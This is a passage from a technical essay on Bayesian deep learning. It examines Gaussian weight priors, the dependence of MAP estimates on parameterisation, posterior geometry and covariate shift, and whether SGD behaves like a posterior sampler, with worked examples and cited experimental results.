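$$K(x,x') = \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[h(u\cdot x)\,h(u\cdot x')\big].$$

For the $\pm1$ units, if all the input weights have the same variance, the prior covariance between the outputs for two inputs is $\omega^2(1 - 2\theta/\pi)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Outputs for inputs 10 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.89, and outputs for perpendicular inputs are uncorrelated. The prior therefore encodes a belief about the task, that inputs pointing in similar directions should get similar answers. Williams's *Computing with Infinite Networks* derives exact covariance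 formulas for smoother, sigmoidal units. Neal notes in the 1996 version of his paper that the limiting functions may be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion. He also concludes that suitably scaled priors remove the need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting.

Ordinary weight decay uses one L2 coefficient for all weights, which implies the same prior variance, $1/(n\lambda)$, in every layer and at every width. To keep the same prior on functions after doubling the number of hidden units, one would have to double the decay on the output weights. Some Bayesian software instead leaves the weights at unit variance and divides each layer's weighted sums by the square root of its number of inputs. Two papers that both report a standard normal prior on weights may therefore have very different priors on functions.

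Scaling with width also doesn't fix the effects of depth. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, sampled functions of one variable from networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and the curves flattened towards horizontal lines as depth increased. A similar loss of variation occurs in wide ReLU networks. If each weight has variance 2 divided by its fan-in and there are no biases, one further hidden layer changes the correlation $\rho$ between the outputs at two inputs to

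$$\rho_{\text{next}} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho}{\pi}.$$

For perpendicular inputs, the correlation is 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.87 after ten. A typical deep network drawn from this prior therefore gives nearly the same output for every input.

### What networks drawn from the prior predict

To examine the prior over functions that Gaussian weights induce, Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for ResNet-20 from a standard normal distribution and ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Different draws favoured different classes, so the average prediction over 100 draws was close to uniform.

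Such an average can hide a strong assumption. Suppose each network gives one favourite class a probability of 0.91 on every image and the other nine classes 0.01 each, and each class is equally likely to be the favourite. The prior average is exactly 0.1 per class, but under this prior two random images have the same label 83% of the time, compared with 10% in CIFAR-10.

Priors with a variance of 2 divided by the fan-in gave the same result, even when Wenzel and colleagues also kept the biases close to zero. When they used small networks to generate synthetic data, unit-variance weights put nearly all the labels in one class. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.05 made the labels less concentrated, but the labels then hardly depended on the inputs.

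Wilson and Izmailov think this is weak evidence against Gaussian priors. They reproduced the effect with a prior variance of 10 and attributed it to the scale of the scores. Large scores make the softmax give one class nearly all the probability. With a smaller variance, each sampled network spread its average probability more evenly over the classes. They also found that the posterior quickly corrected the scale when they trained on 10, 100 and then 1,000 images.

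Their reply addresses the size of the scores but not how much they vary between images. The class probabilities averaged over a dataset look uniform both when a network recognises different classes in different images and when it is unsure about every image. The synthetic networks with a standard deviation of 0.05 suggest that shrinking the weights may produce the second outcome.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, propose checking a prior by calculating how often two labels for the same input would differ under it. For two classes whose scores each have a prior variance of 1,000, they find that the labels would differ 2% of the time. At a variance of 1, the same calculation gives 36%. CIFAR-10 contains mostly clear images with carefully checked labels, so disagreement should be rare. A believable prior for such data needs large scores that also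 change from image to image, and a single variance shared by all weights gives little control over both at once. Adlam and colleagues point out that many of these priors come from initialisation schemes. Practitioners chose those schemes largely by trial and error to make optimisation easier, so there is no reason to expect the resulting priors to describe anyone's beliefs.

### Do trained weights reveal a better prior?

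One could look for a better prior in networks that already work. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) studies the weights of several image classifiers trained with SGD, without weight decay so that a Gaussian prior wouldn't shape the results.

In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the weights were heavy-tailed, with more values near zero and more very large values than a Gaussian would give. A Laplace distribution, whose negative logarithm penalises the absolute size of each weight, fitted better. In ResNet-20, the early layers were also heavy-tailed, but the later ones were close to Gaussian. In convolutional layers, which apply a small filter at every position in an image, neighbouring weights within a 3-by-3 filter tended to have similar values, whereas the usual independent Gaussian prior assumes no correlation between them.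 In ResNet-20, this correlation grew stronger in later layers.

Fortuin and colleagues justify learning from these weights by comparing the procedure to expectation maximisation, which alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and refitting the prior to the inferred weights. But the refitting step requires samples from the posterior, and a trained network is a single point. Suppose many weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1, and we measure each once with noise of variance 1. The maximum-likelihood estimates have a variance of 2 because they include the noise. The MAP estimates under the correct prior have a variance of 0.5 because the prior shrinks them. Expectation maximisation adds the posterior variance, also 0.5, to the variance of the MAP estimates and recovers the correct value of 1. A histogram of trained weights can therefore give the wrong width for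 the prior even when training works perfectly.

The shape of the histogram may be more informative, but it too depends on the training procedure. Weights that SGD barely moves keep the distribution they started with. A convolutional filter's gradient is a weighted sum of image patches or of the previous layer's outputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, so training tends to make neighbouring weights similar. This similarity could reflect a real regularity that a prior should include, or it could result only from how gradient descent builds filters.

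Using the same data to suggest a prior and then update it also risks overfitting. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that they used the trained weights only to choose a family of distributions, not to fit its parameters. Their better evidence comes from sampling the posterior under the new priors, where heavy-tailed priors improved test error and log-likelihood in fully connected networks and correlated Gaussian priors improved classification in ResNets. The priors' effect on the best posterior temperature differed between the two architectures. Heavy-tailed priors made confidence less accurate on rotated digits but more accurate on a similar dataset of clothing images. Trained weights are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about priors, but testing those hypotheses requires predictions on held-out data.

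### Can the architecture make up for a vague prior?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that a broad Gaussian prior is adequate because the architecture already contains the important assumptions. Whatever its weights, a convolutional network treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears in an image. They cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%. Adding L2 regularisation gained only another 2 percentage points. The experiment still trained a classifier on top of the random filters, so it shows that the filters preserve useful information about images, but not that a complete network drawn from the prior is a plausible classifier.

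They tested the induced prior more directly with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits. Across networks drawn from the prior, scores for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than scores for two different digits, at every prior variance they tried. They also estimated the probability that a ResNet-20 prior assigns to the CIFAR-10 training labels. This probability fell as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, so the induced prior favours real labels over noise. This is a weak test, because a prior could pass it and still expect far too many images to share a class. Wilson and Izmailov consider the correlations between images more important than the scale, because data correct the scale quickly but the correlations still matter in very large datasets.

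Izmailov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the details of the weight prior matter little. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive sampler that calculates every gradient on the full training set, they got good predictions over a wide range of Gaussian prior variances. Very small variances made the predictions worse, but they were better than an SGD-trained network's at every variance tried on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, with one run of 40 samples each.

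They also compared three families of priors on IMDB, using 80 samples from one run for each:

| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per review |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | −0.304 |

The standard IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.002, not counting sampler error. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but the accuracies are clearly close. The Gaussian and logistic priors had the same variance, 1/40, and the logistic has somewhat heavier tails. One component of the mixture had a variance of only 1/160, so comparing the mixture with the other two priors changes the scale as well as the shape.

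Izmailov and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the prior on weights. Their results support this for the priors they tried, all of which treat the weights as independent and centre them on zero. They did not test the spatially correlated priors that Fortuin and colleagues recommend for convolutional networks. Similar accuracy across priors also does not mean that the priors are good, because they may share the same faults, or there may be enough data to hide those faults.

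### Priors set directly on functions

Tran and colleagues begin with the functions they want and then look for a weight prior that produces them. Their target is a Gaussian process, whose kernel sets how large the functions are and how quickly they vary. The method adjusts the variances of the weights and biases in each layer as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs, and draw functions from both the Gaussian process and the network's current prior at those inputs.
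2. Train a second network to tell the two sets of functions apart. Its success gives an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one distribution to turn it into the other.
3. Change the prior variances slightly to reduce this distance, and repeat.

All of this happens before the network is trained on any labels. In the simplest version, the adjusted prior on weights is still Gaussian but has a different variance in each layer. For LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, the adjusted prior no longer favoured a single class across the whole dataset.

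The slowest step is drawing functions from the Gaussian process, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of chosen inputs. Tran and colleagues therefore used only 32 images at a time for CIFAR-10. The running time doesn't depend directly on the size of the dataset, and they say a laptop can run the method for a small network in reasonable time. For comparison, they tuned the four prior variances of a one-hidden-layer network by cross-validation. Trying all 6,561 combinations took more than a day on 512 processor cores and gave only marginally better results.

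They compared four priors on CIFAR-10 by sampling the posterior of three architectures. Two of the priors were hierarchical, meaning that the variance in each layer is unknown and is inferred from the data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Unit Gaussian | Gaussian, matched | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 74.65 | 75.15 | 75.22 | 76.51 |
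| ResNet-20 | 85.34 | 86.86 | 87.26 | 88.20 |
| VGG-16 | 81.47 | 83.34 | 86.03 | 87.03 |

Matching the prior to a Gaussian process helped in every case, but for the two larger networks, most of the gain came from learning each layer's variance from the data. VGG-16 gained 4.6 points from this hierarchical prior and a further 1.0 from matching. These gains are much larger than the differences between the three families on IMDB, which suggests that the variance of each layer can matter more than the exact shape of the distribution.

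The choice of target also needs a justification. Tran and colleagues admit that using a Gaussian process is "essentially heuristic", and under their kernel two images are similar when the distance between them is small. The simple classifier that reached only 54% on CIFAR-10 used a kernel of this type on raw pixels. Wilson and Izmailov warn that making a network resemble such a model could discard the assumptions that make networks useful. Tran and colleagues' method probably avoids the worst of this loss because it changes only the prior on the weights and keeps the convolutional architecture, so the network matches the target imperfectly.

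A matched Gaussian prior also corresponds to weight decay, with a separate L2 coefficient of $1/(ns_l^2)$ for each layer $l$, where $s_l^2$ is that layer's prior variance. Tran and colleagues tested this by training networks to the MAP estimate. On small classification problems, the matched prior did significantly better than a unit Gaussian and about as well as early stopping. With the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, neither prior was clearly better, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising very deep networks.

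## What does a single trained network have in common with the posterior?

Suppose training finds the MAP estimate exactly, despite normalisation layers, AdamW and the other complications. The trained network is then the highest point of the posterior density. This is a weaker connection to the posterior than it sounds, because reparameterising the weights can move that point, and in a network with many weights it looks very little like a random draw from the posterior.

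### The mode depends on how one writes the weights

Let $\theta$ have a standard normal distribution, so that its density peaks at 0, and let $\phi = e^{\theta}$. The peak of $\theta$ corresponds to $\phi = 1$, but the density of $\phi$ peaks at 0.37, because changing variables rescales the density:

$$p(\phi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right| = \frac{p(\theta)}{\phi}.$$

The density of $\theta$ is 0.24 at $\theta=-1$ and 0.40 at $\theta=0$. But a short interval around $\theta=-1$ maps to an interval of $\phi$ only 0.37 times as long. The shorter interval contains the same probability, so the density of $\phi$ there is 0.66, while the density at $\phi=1$ is still 0.40.

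The discrepancy remains after observing data. Suppose a network outputs $e^{\theta}$ for every input, and we observe one label, 2, with noise variance 1. The MAP estimate of $\theta$ gives an output of 1.69. Someone who uses $\phi = e^{\theta}$ as the parameter and converts the prior correctly has the same model and beliefs, but their MAP estimate gives an output of 1.00. The average output over the posterior is 1.43 for both of them. The maximum-likelihood output is 2 for both, because the likelihood is not a density over the weights and so doesn't need rescaling.

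Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, show that a suitable change of variables can make any chosen weights the MAP estimate, whatever the data. For example, suppose the one-weight network whose posterior is centred on 1.6 stores $u = (w-7)^3$ in place of $w$. The derivative $du/dw$ is zero at $w=7$, so the density of $u$ is infinite there and the MAP estimate becomes $w=7$. They also trained a linear model with its weights stored as reciprocals. Ordinary MAP training favours small weights, but the reciprocal version lost this preference and fitted a less smooth curve.

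Nobody trains networks in cubed coordinates, and Qiu and colleagues themselves question how much the problem matters in practice, since researchers developed today's architectures and training methods around the standard parameterisation. That is a reasonable defence of L2 regularisation as a technique, but it doesn't help the Bayesian interpretation much, because two people with the same beliefs and data should not reach different conclusions just because they store the weights differently.

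### The most probable function

Wolpert objected that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function, and he derived the correction needed to get from one to the other. His objection is easy to overlook. For example, *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) still treats finding the most probable model as equivalent to finding the most probable parameters.

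He represents a function as the list of its outputs on a finite set of possible inputs. In the simplest case there are as many outputs in the list as weights in the network. The posterior density of the function is then, up to a constant,

$$p(f_w \mid D) \propto \frac{p(w \mid D)}{J(w)}, \qquad J(w) = \left|\det \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w_j}\right| .$$

One therefore finds the most probable function by adding $\log J(w)$ to the negative log-posterior before minimising it. This correction favours weights that can change a lot while barely changing the function, because $J$ is small at such weights. If the network is linear in its weights, $J$ is constant and the correction has no effect.

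Wolpert's example is a network with one layer and one output, $f_w(x) = \tanh(w \cdot x)$, where every input consists of a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Each weight then controls the output for one input, and the correction is

$$\log J(w) = -2\sum_k \log\cosh w_k .$$

This term falls as the weights grow, so it pushes them away from zero. It falls because tanh flattens out, so a wide range of large weights gives almost the same output. With one example per input and no weight decay, the push is strong enough that the corrected objective has no minimum.

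With weight decay, the corrected objective has a minimum, but it can be far from the conventional one. In one of Wolpert's settings, there is a single label of 0.5 and the objective is squared error plus $0.6w^2$. Conventional training gives an output of 0.30, the corrected objective gives 0.85, and the average output over the posterior is 0.27. The most probable weights here come much closer to the Bayesian prediction than the most probable function does.

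The average doesn't need a correction because it involves probabilities of regions, and those don't depend on the coordinates. Where a change of variables makes the density higher, it makes the corresponding region smaller by the same factor:

$$\int f\, p(f \mid D)\, df = \int f_w\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

No choice of prior lets the old training objective find the most probable function while also preserving the old posterior averages. Since $J$ doesn't depend on the training data, it can be absorbed into a new prior proportional to $p(w)J(w)$. Training with the old L2 penalty then finds the most probable function under the new prior. But the new prior also changes every posterior average. In the tanh example, the average output falls from 0.27 to 0.17.

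The correction has a serious problem in networks with hidden layers. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, changing its input weights has no effect on the function, so $J$ is zero and the density of the function is infinite regardless of the labels. Wolpert saw this partly as an argument for removing hidden units during training, though he acknowledged that the prior has to compensate or the data would not affect the answer. Qiu and colleagues treat it as a pathology. They prove that symmetries, such as being able to swap two hidden units, create infinite densities in almost any network, and they remove these infinities by adding a small constant to the matrix used to compute $J$.

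They also show that the most probable function depends on the inputs used to compare functions. In a synthetic regression problem, searching for the most probable function gave lower test error than ordinary MAP training when the model was correct and the comparison inputs were suitable, but it underfitted badly when the model overestimated the noise tenfold. For large networks, they used an approximation that needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, with a 50-layer network pretrained on a larger image collection, the approximation raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.6% to 2.1%.

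The most probable function does not reliably approximate the posterior average either. Qiu and colleagues tested this with a curve made of two bumps whose heights were exponentials of the weights, much like $\phi$ above. The most probable function was closer to the average only when the prior was wide. Using the mode over functions instead of the mode over weights removes the dependence on how one writes the weights, but the result is still a single point.

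### How far is a typical draw from the mode?

As with the scale-invariant weights earlier, draws from an independent Gaussian prior over $d$ weights have norms close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, this is about $520\sigma$, and the norm's standard deviation is only about $0.7\sigma$. The prior's mode is at zero, where the density is about $e^{135{,}000}$ times that at a typical draw, but the region around zero is so small that practically no draws land in it. They land in a thin shell far from the centre, which *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes as a "soap-bubble".

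The same gap appears in the training objective. A typical draw from the prior has a penalty of 135,000, or 2.7 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 per image. An optimiser would immediately shrink such weights, even though they are typical under the prior.

Data usually move the centre of the distribution but leave its geometry similar. For any Gaussian posterior over $d$ parameters, the negative log-density of a draw exceeds the minimum by $d/2$ on average. *Investigating the Hard State of MAXI J1820+070* (2024), a study of a black hole, uses this fact to check its sampler. The model has 24 parameters, so a typical draw should fit worse than the best fit by about 23 on the chi-squared scale, which is twice the negative log-density. If the samples fit much better than that, the sampler has not yet reached the right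 region. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) concludes from similar Gaussian examples that in high dimensions even a MAP estimate is typically a poor summary of a posterior.

Draws from neural network posteriors spread widely, even though these posteriors aren't Gaussian. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's. Their prior variance was 1/5, which implies that a typical draw has a weight norm of roughly 230 or more.

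Data can fix a combination of weights while leaving each one nearly free. If the data determined the sum of 1,000 independent weights exactly, the standard deviation of each weight would fall by only 0.05%. A histogram of individual weights could therefore look like the prior even when the data have narrowed the posterior to a small set of functions.

A single trained network's predictions also differ from the posterior's. Izmailov and colleagues found that the top class from one SGD-trained network matched that of the posterior average on 85% of CIFAR-10 test images, while one run of the sampler matched the other two runs combined on 94%. Some of the disagreement between SGD and the posterior follows from the SGD network's lower accuracy, and the two methods also used different prior variances. The study also found that individual posterior draws fit worse than SGD solutions, as one would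 expect if draws come from the shell and SGD moves towards a peak, so a single draw isn't a good stand-in for a trained network either.

A network posterior also has many peaks. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, gives a different weight vector but the same function. A layer of 256 units has about $10^{507}$ orderings, and *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) puts the corresponding number for an 18-layer ResNet at around $10^{6000}$. These copies make the same predictions, so finding just one of them loses nothing. Peaks with different predictions are more of a problem, because a trained network shows only one of the predictions that the data support. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) finds that small overparameterised networks can have several such peaks, although often only one has significant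 posterior probability when the inputs are high-dimensional and there are nearly as many examples as hidden units.

### Directions that the data leave free

The difference between the MAP estimate and the posterior is easy to calculate in ridge regression, which fits a linear function $f_w(x) = w\cdot x$ with an L2 penalty. With 1,000 weights and 200 training examples, at least 800 independent directions $v$ are perpendicular to every training input. Moving the weights along $v$ doesn't change any prediction on the training data, so the likelihood is constant along $v$. The posterior for $v\cdot w$ is therefore the same as the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, whereas the MAP estimate sets $v\cdot w$ to exactly zero.

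For a smaller example, take two weights, noise and prior variances of 1, and a single training input $(1,0)$ with label 2. The first weight has posterior mean 1 and variance 0.5. The second still has its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a new input $(1,3)$, the MAP estimate and the posterior average both predict 1. But the MAP prediction has variance 1, from the noise alone, while the posterior predictive has variance 10.5. Most of the extra variance comes from the second weight, which the data don't constrain.

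In a linear model, the free directions therefore widen the Bayesian forecast, as they should, without changing its mean. In a nonlinear network, they can also change the mean. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ and the data have fixed $w_1$ at 1 but left $w_2$ free. For the input $(1,3)$, the MAP estimate sets $w_2$ to 0 and gives an output of 1. Averaging over $w_2$ gives 1.76, because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero but leaves positive ones unchanged.

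Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, identified this effect in image classifiers. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weights from those pixels always multiply zero, so they don't affect the likelihood. Under an independent Gaussian prior, their posterior equals their prior, and the MAP estimate sets them to zero. If those pixels aren't black in a test image, a network drawn from the posterior multiplies their values by random weights and passes the result to the next layer, while the MAP network multiplies them by zero.

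The argument extends to any linear relation that holds across all the training inputs, such as two pixels that always have equal brightness. The corresponding combination of first-layer weights has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. In convolutional networks, the relation has to hold within every small patch that the filters process. Noise in the test images breaks such relations, but shifting an image leaves its patches mostly intact.

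To check this, Izmailov and colleagues measured the first-layer weights along directions in which the MNIST images vary a lot or hardly at all. Along the directions with little variation, the posterior samples had almost exactly the prior's distribution, and the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 directions with the least variation, the posterior average got worse but the MAP network did not. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected the two about equally. This effect may help explain why the posterior average got 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images right, while the trained network got 69%.

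Free directions can matter without any corruption if the training set is very small. Izmailov and colleagues also compared the two methods on ordinary MNIST test images after training on a few examples:

| Training examples | MAP accuracy | Posterior average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

In the earlier Gaussian simulation, by contrast, averaging helped most with few observations. Aitchison's 1975 theorem guarantees an advantage for averaging only when problems are drawn from the prior. The independent Gaussian prior implies that a border pixel is as likely to matter as a central one, which is implausible for handwritten digits, and 50 examples are too few to correct many such assumptions.

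The MAP estimate avoids the damage because the prior happens to peak at a harmless value. With a Gaussian prior centred on 1, the MAP weights from the black pixels would all be 1, and border noise would affect the MAP network too. Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks with SGD and no weight decay. Without the penalty, the weights from the black pixels have no gradient, so they keep their initial values. These networks were fairly robust when the initial weights were small, and mostly less robust when they were larger. Small weights in these directions protect a trained network, whether they come from the penalty or the initialisation.

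A better prior can give the posterior average the same protection. Izmailov and colleagues used the training images, but not their labels, to find directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and reduced the prior variance of the first-layer weights in those directions. This made the posterior average considerably more robust in most of their tests. The free directions are therefore more a reason to distrust the standard prior than to prefer a single network in general. If the border pixels did carry information about new images, the MAP network would ignore it, and its predictions would be no less confident.

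### Training that stops before the minimum

Real training may not reach the MAP estimate. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient over the full training set, which should approach zero if training settles at a stationary point of the loss. It shrank on CIFAR-10 and in training BERT, a language model, when the optimiser worked well. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew on ImageNet, a large image collection, while the optimisers were still making progress. At a MAP estimate, the gradient of the data term only has to cancel that of the penalty, so these measurements can't show whether training reached one unless they include the penalty. But they suggest that the weights were still moving when training ended. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*,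 start from evidence that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely, and gradient noise is one possible cause.

People sometimes deliberately stop training before it reaches the minimum of the training objective. The usual method is to watch the error on held-out data and stop when it begins to rise. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) instead proposes stopping when the gradients are so small that they probably reflect the particular training sample rather than the true loss.

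The weights of an early-stopped network depend on where training began. In the one-weight network with four labels averaging 2, the penalised loss has its minimum at 1.6. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 1.38 after 15 steps if it starts from 0, and 1.79 if it starts from 3. Someone who took these for MAP estimates would infer prior variances of about 0.56 and 2.1, although the prior variance was 1 in both runs.

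Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, give a different Bayesian interpretation of training that stops before convergence. The initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution, and each training step changes that distribution. A network trained for $t$ steps is therefore a draw from the distribution after $t$ steps, which one can treat as an approximation to the posterior. As training continues, the draws fit the data better, but the distribution also narrows. Maclaurin and colleagues track both changes to estimate a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model, and use this bound to decide when to stop training.

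The one-weight network shows how rough the approximation can be. If the initial weight is drawn from the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, the bound is highest after 11 steps. The distribution then has mean 1.23 and variance 0.05, whereas the posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. With further training the mean approaches 1.6 but the variance approaches zero, so the distribution concentrates at the MAP estimate.

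## Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the posterior?

Gradient descent moves the weight in the one-weight network to the MAP estimate, and nothing pushes it away again. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step, which keeps the weight moving. With the right amount of noise, the share of time the weight spends in each region equals the posterior probability of that region. SGD's steps are also noisy because its batches are chosen at random. According to the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025), SGD samples from the posterior "with some adjustments or sometimes without much of adjustment", but the adjustments matter a great deal.

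### Gradient steps plus the right noise

Langevin dynamics repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,n\nabla L(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers and $L$ is the penalised training objective. In the one-weight network, the gradient of $nL$ is $5(w-1.6)$. Each step therefore shrinks the weight's distance from 1.6 by a fraction $2.5\epsilon$. This reduces the variance by about $5\epsilon$ times its current value, while the noise adds $\epsilon$. The two effects balance at a variance of 0.2, which is the posterior variance. Noise of variance $T\epsilon$ would instead give the posterior at temperature $T$.

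The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the long-run variance is 0.2025, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is 0.23.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, replaces the full gradient with the gradient $\hat g$ on a random batch. With the learning rate $\eta = \epsilon n/2$, the update is SGD with added noise:

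$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\hat g(w) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{n}}\;\xi .$$

The batch also adds noise, which the algorithm has to keep small. In a direction where the gradients of single examples have variance $c$, a batch of size $B$ adds variance $\eta^2c/B$ per step, while the deliberate noise adds $2\eta/n$. The ratio of the first to the second is $\eta nc/2B$. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and $c=1$, the batch noise is 25 times as strong as the deliberate noise at $\eta = 0.1$, but only a fortieth as strong at $\eta = 0.0001$. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that with a constant step size the algorithm generally overestimates the posterior's spread. Smaller steps reduce this error but explore the weights more slowly.

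The run must also be long enough for the algorithm to move between the posterior's many peaks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, accept that in principle the algorithm samples a deep network's posterior, but only after unrealistically long runs.

Run length matters even when the noise is tiny. Suppose the loss has two valleys. Without noise, a training run stays in whichever valley it enters. With any noise at all, an infinitely long run crosses between them and divides its time according to their posterior probabilities. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the general point that the order in which noise goes to zero and time goes to infinity can change the result. One therefore can't treat noiseless training as the low-temperature limit of the posterior.

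### How SGD spreads around a minimum

Ordinary SGD has only the batch noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature set by the learning rate and batch size. By the calculation above, that temperature is $\eta nc/2B$, so only particular settings would give $T=1$. In real networks, the batch noise is much stronger in some directions than in others.

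Mandt and colleagues work out the consequences near a single minimum. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance $C/B$, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic with curvature matrix $A$. SGD with a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

For a log-likelihood loss, $C$ is close to $A$ if the network's predicted probabilities are right and the penalty is weak. Setting $C = A$ gives

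$$\Sigma_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,I, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{posterior}} = (nA)^{-1}.$$

SGD spreads the weights equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. In a sharply curved direction, the loss pulls the weights back harder, but the gradients are also noisier, and the two effects cancel. The table shows the variances for 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1.

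| Curvature | Posterior variance | SGD variance | Temperature that would match SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

SGD therefore varies too much in sharp directions and too little in flat ones, and no single temperature describes both. The mismatch is worst in directions the data don't constrain, where the batches add no noise, so SGD with weight decay converges to the MAP estimate of zero.

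Tuning the learning rate only partly corrects the mismatch between SGD's distribution and the posterior. Mandt and colleagues derive the rate that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, $\eta = 2Bd/(n\,\mathrm{tr}\,C)$, where $d$ is the number of weights. When $C = A$, this rate makes SGD's variance match the posterior's in a direction of average curvature. Sampling the exact posterior requires replacing the learning rate with the matrix $(2B/n)\,C^{-1}$, which takes smaller steps where the gradients are noisier. For ResNet-20, that matrix would have about 73 billion entries. Adding momentum changes the scale of SGD's distribution but not its shape.

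The predicted covariances closely matched those of real SGD runs on a linear regression problem about wine quality. The assumptions behind the predictions fit deep networks less well. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites reports that the assumptions of constant Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss often fail for two large image classifiers on CIFAR-100.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, drop the restriction to one quadratic valley. They find that SGD's long-run distribution resembles $e^{-E(w)/\eta}$, where the energy $E$ depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the state that SGD visits most need not be the global minimum. For example, suppose a one-dimensional loss has a valley of depth 1 where the gradients have variance 2, and another of depth 0.8 where they have variance 1. With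 small steps, SGD eventually spends nearly all its time in the valley with the larger ratio of depth to variance. This is the shallower valley, with a ratio of 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the deeper one. The posterior, however, increasingly favours the deeper valley as $n$ grows.

### Do training runs find the functions that the posterior favours?

Even if SGD samples weights from the wrong distribution, it could still produce functions in the right proportions, because many weight settings compute the same function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) tested this. In its main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all images in a set of 100 test images.

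To estimate the probability that SGD finds a given function, they trained the network up to a million times from new random weights and counted how often each function appeared. Each run stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training image correctly. They could not sample the network's posterior, so they used the posterior of the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network. For squared error, they drew a million sets of test outputs from this posterior, labeled each output by its sign, and counted the functions again. Cross-entropy required a further approximation.

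There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images with two classes. The same few tens of these functions had 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For each of them, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar though often looser agreement with other optimisers, a convolutional network on clothing images and a recurrent network on film reviews.

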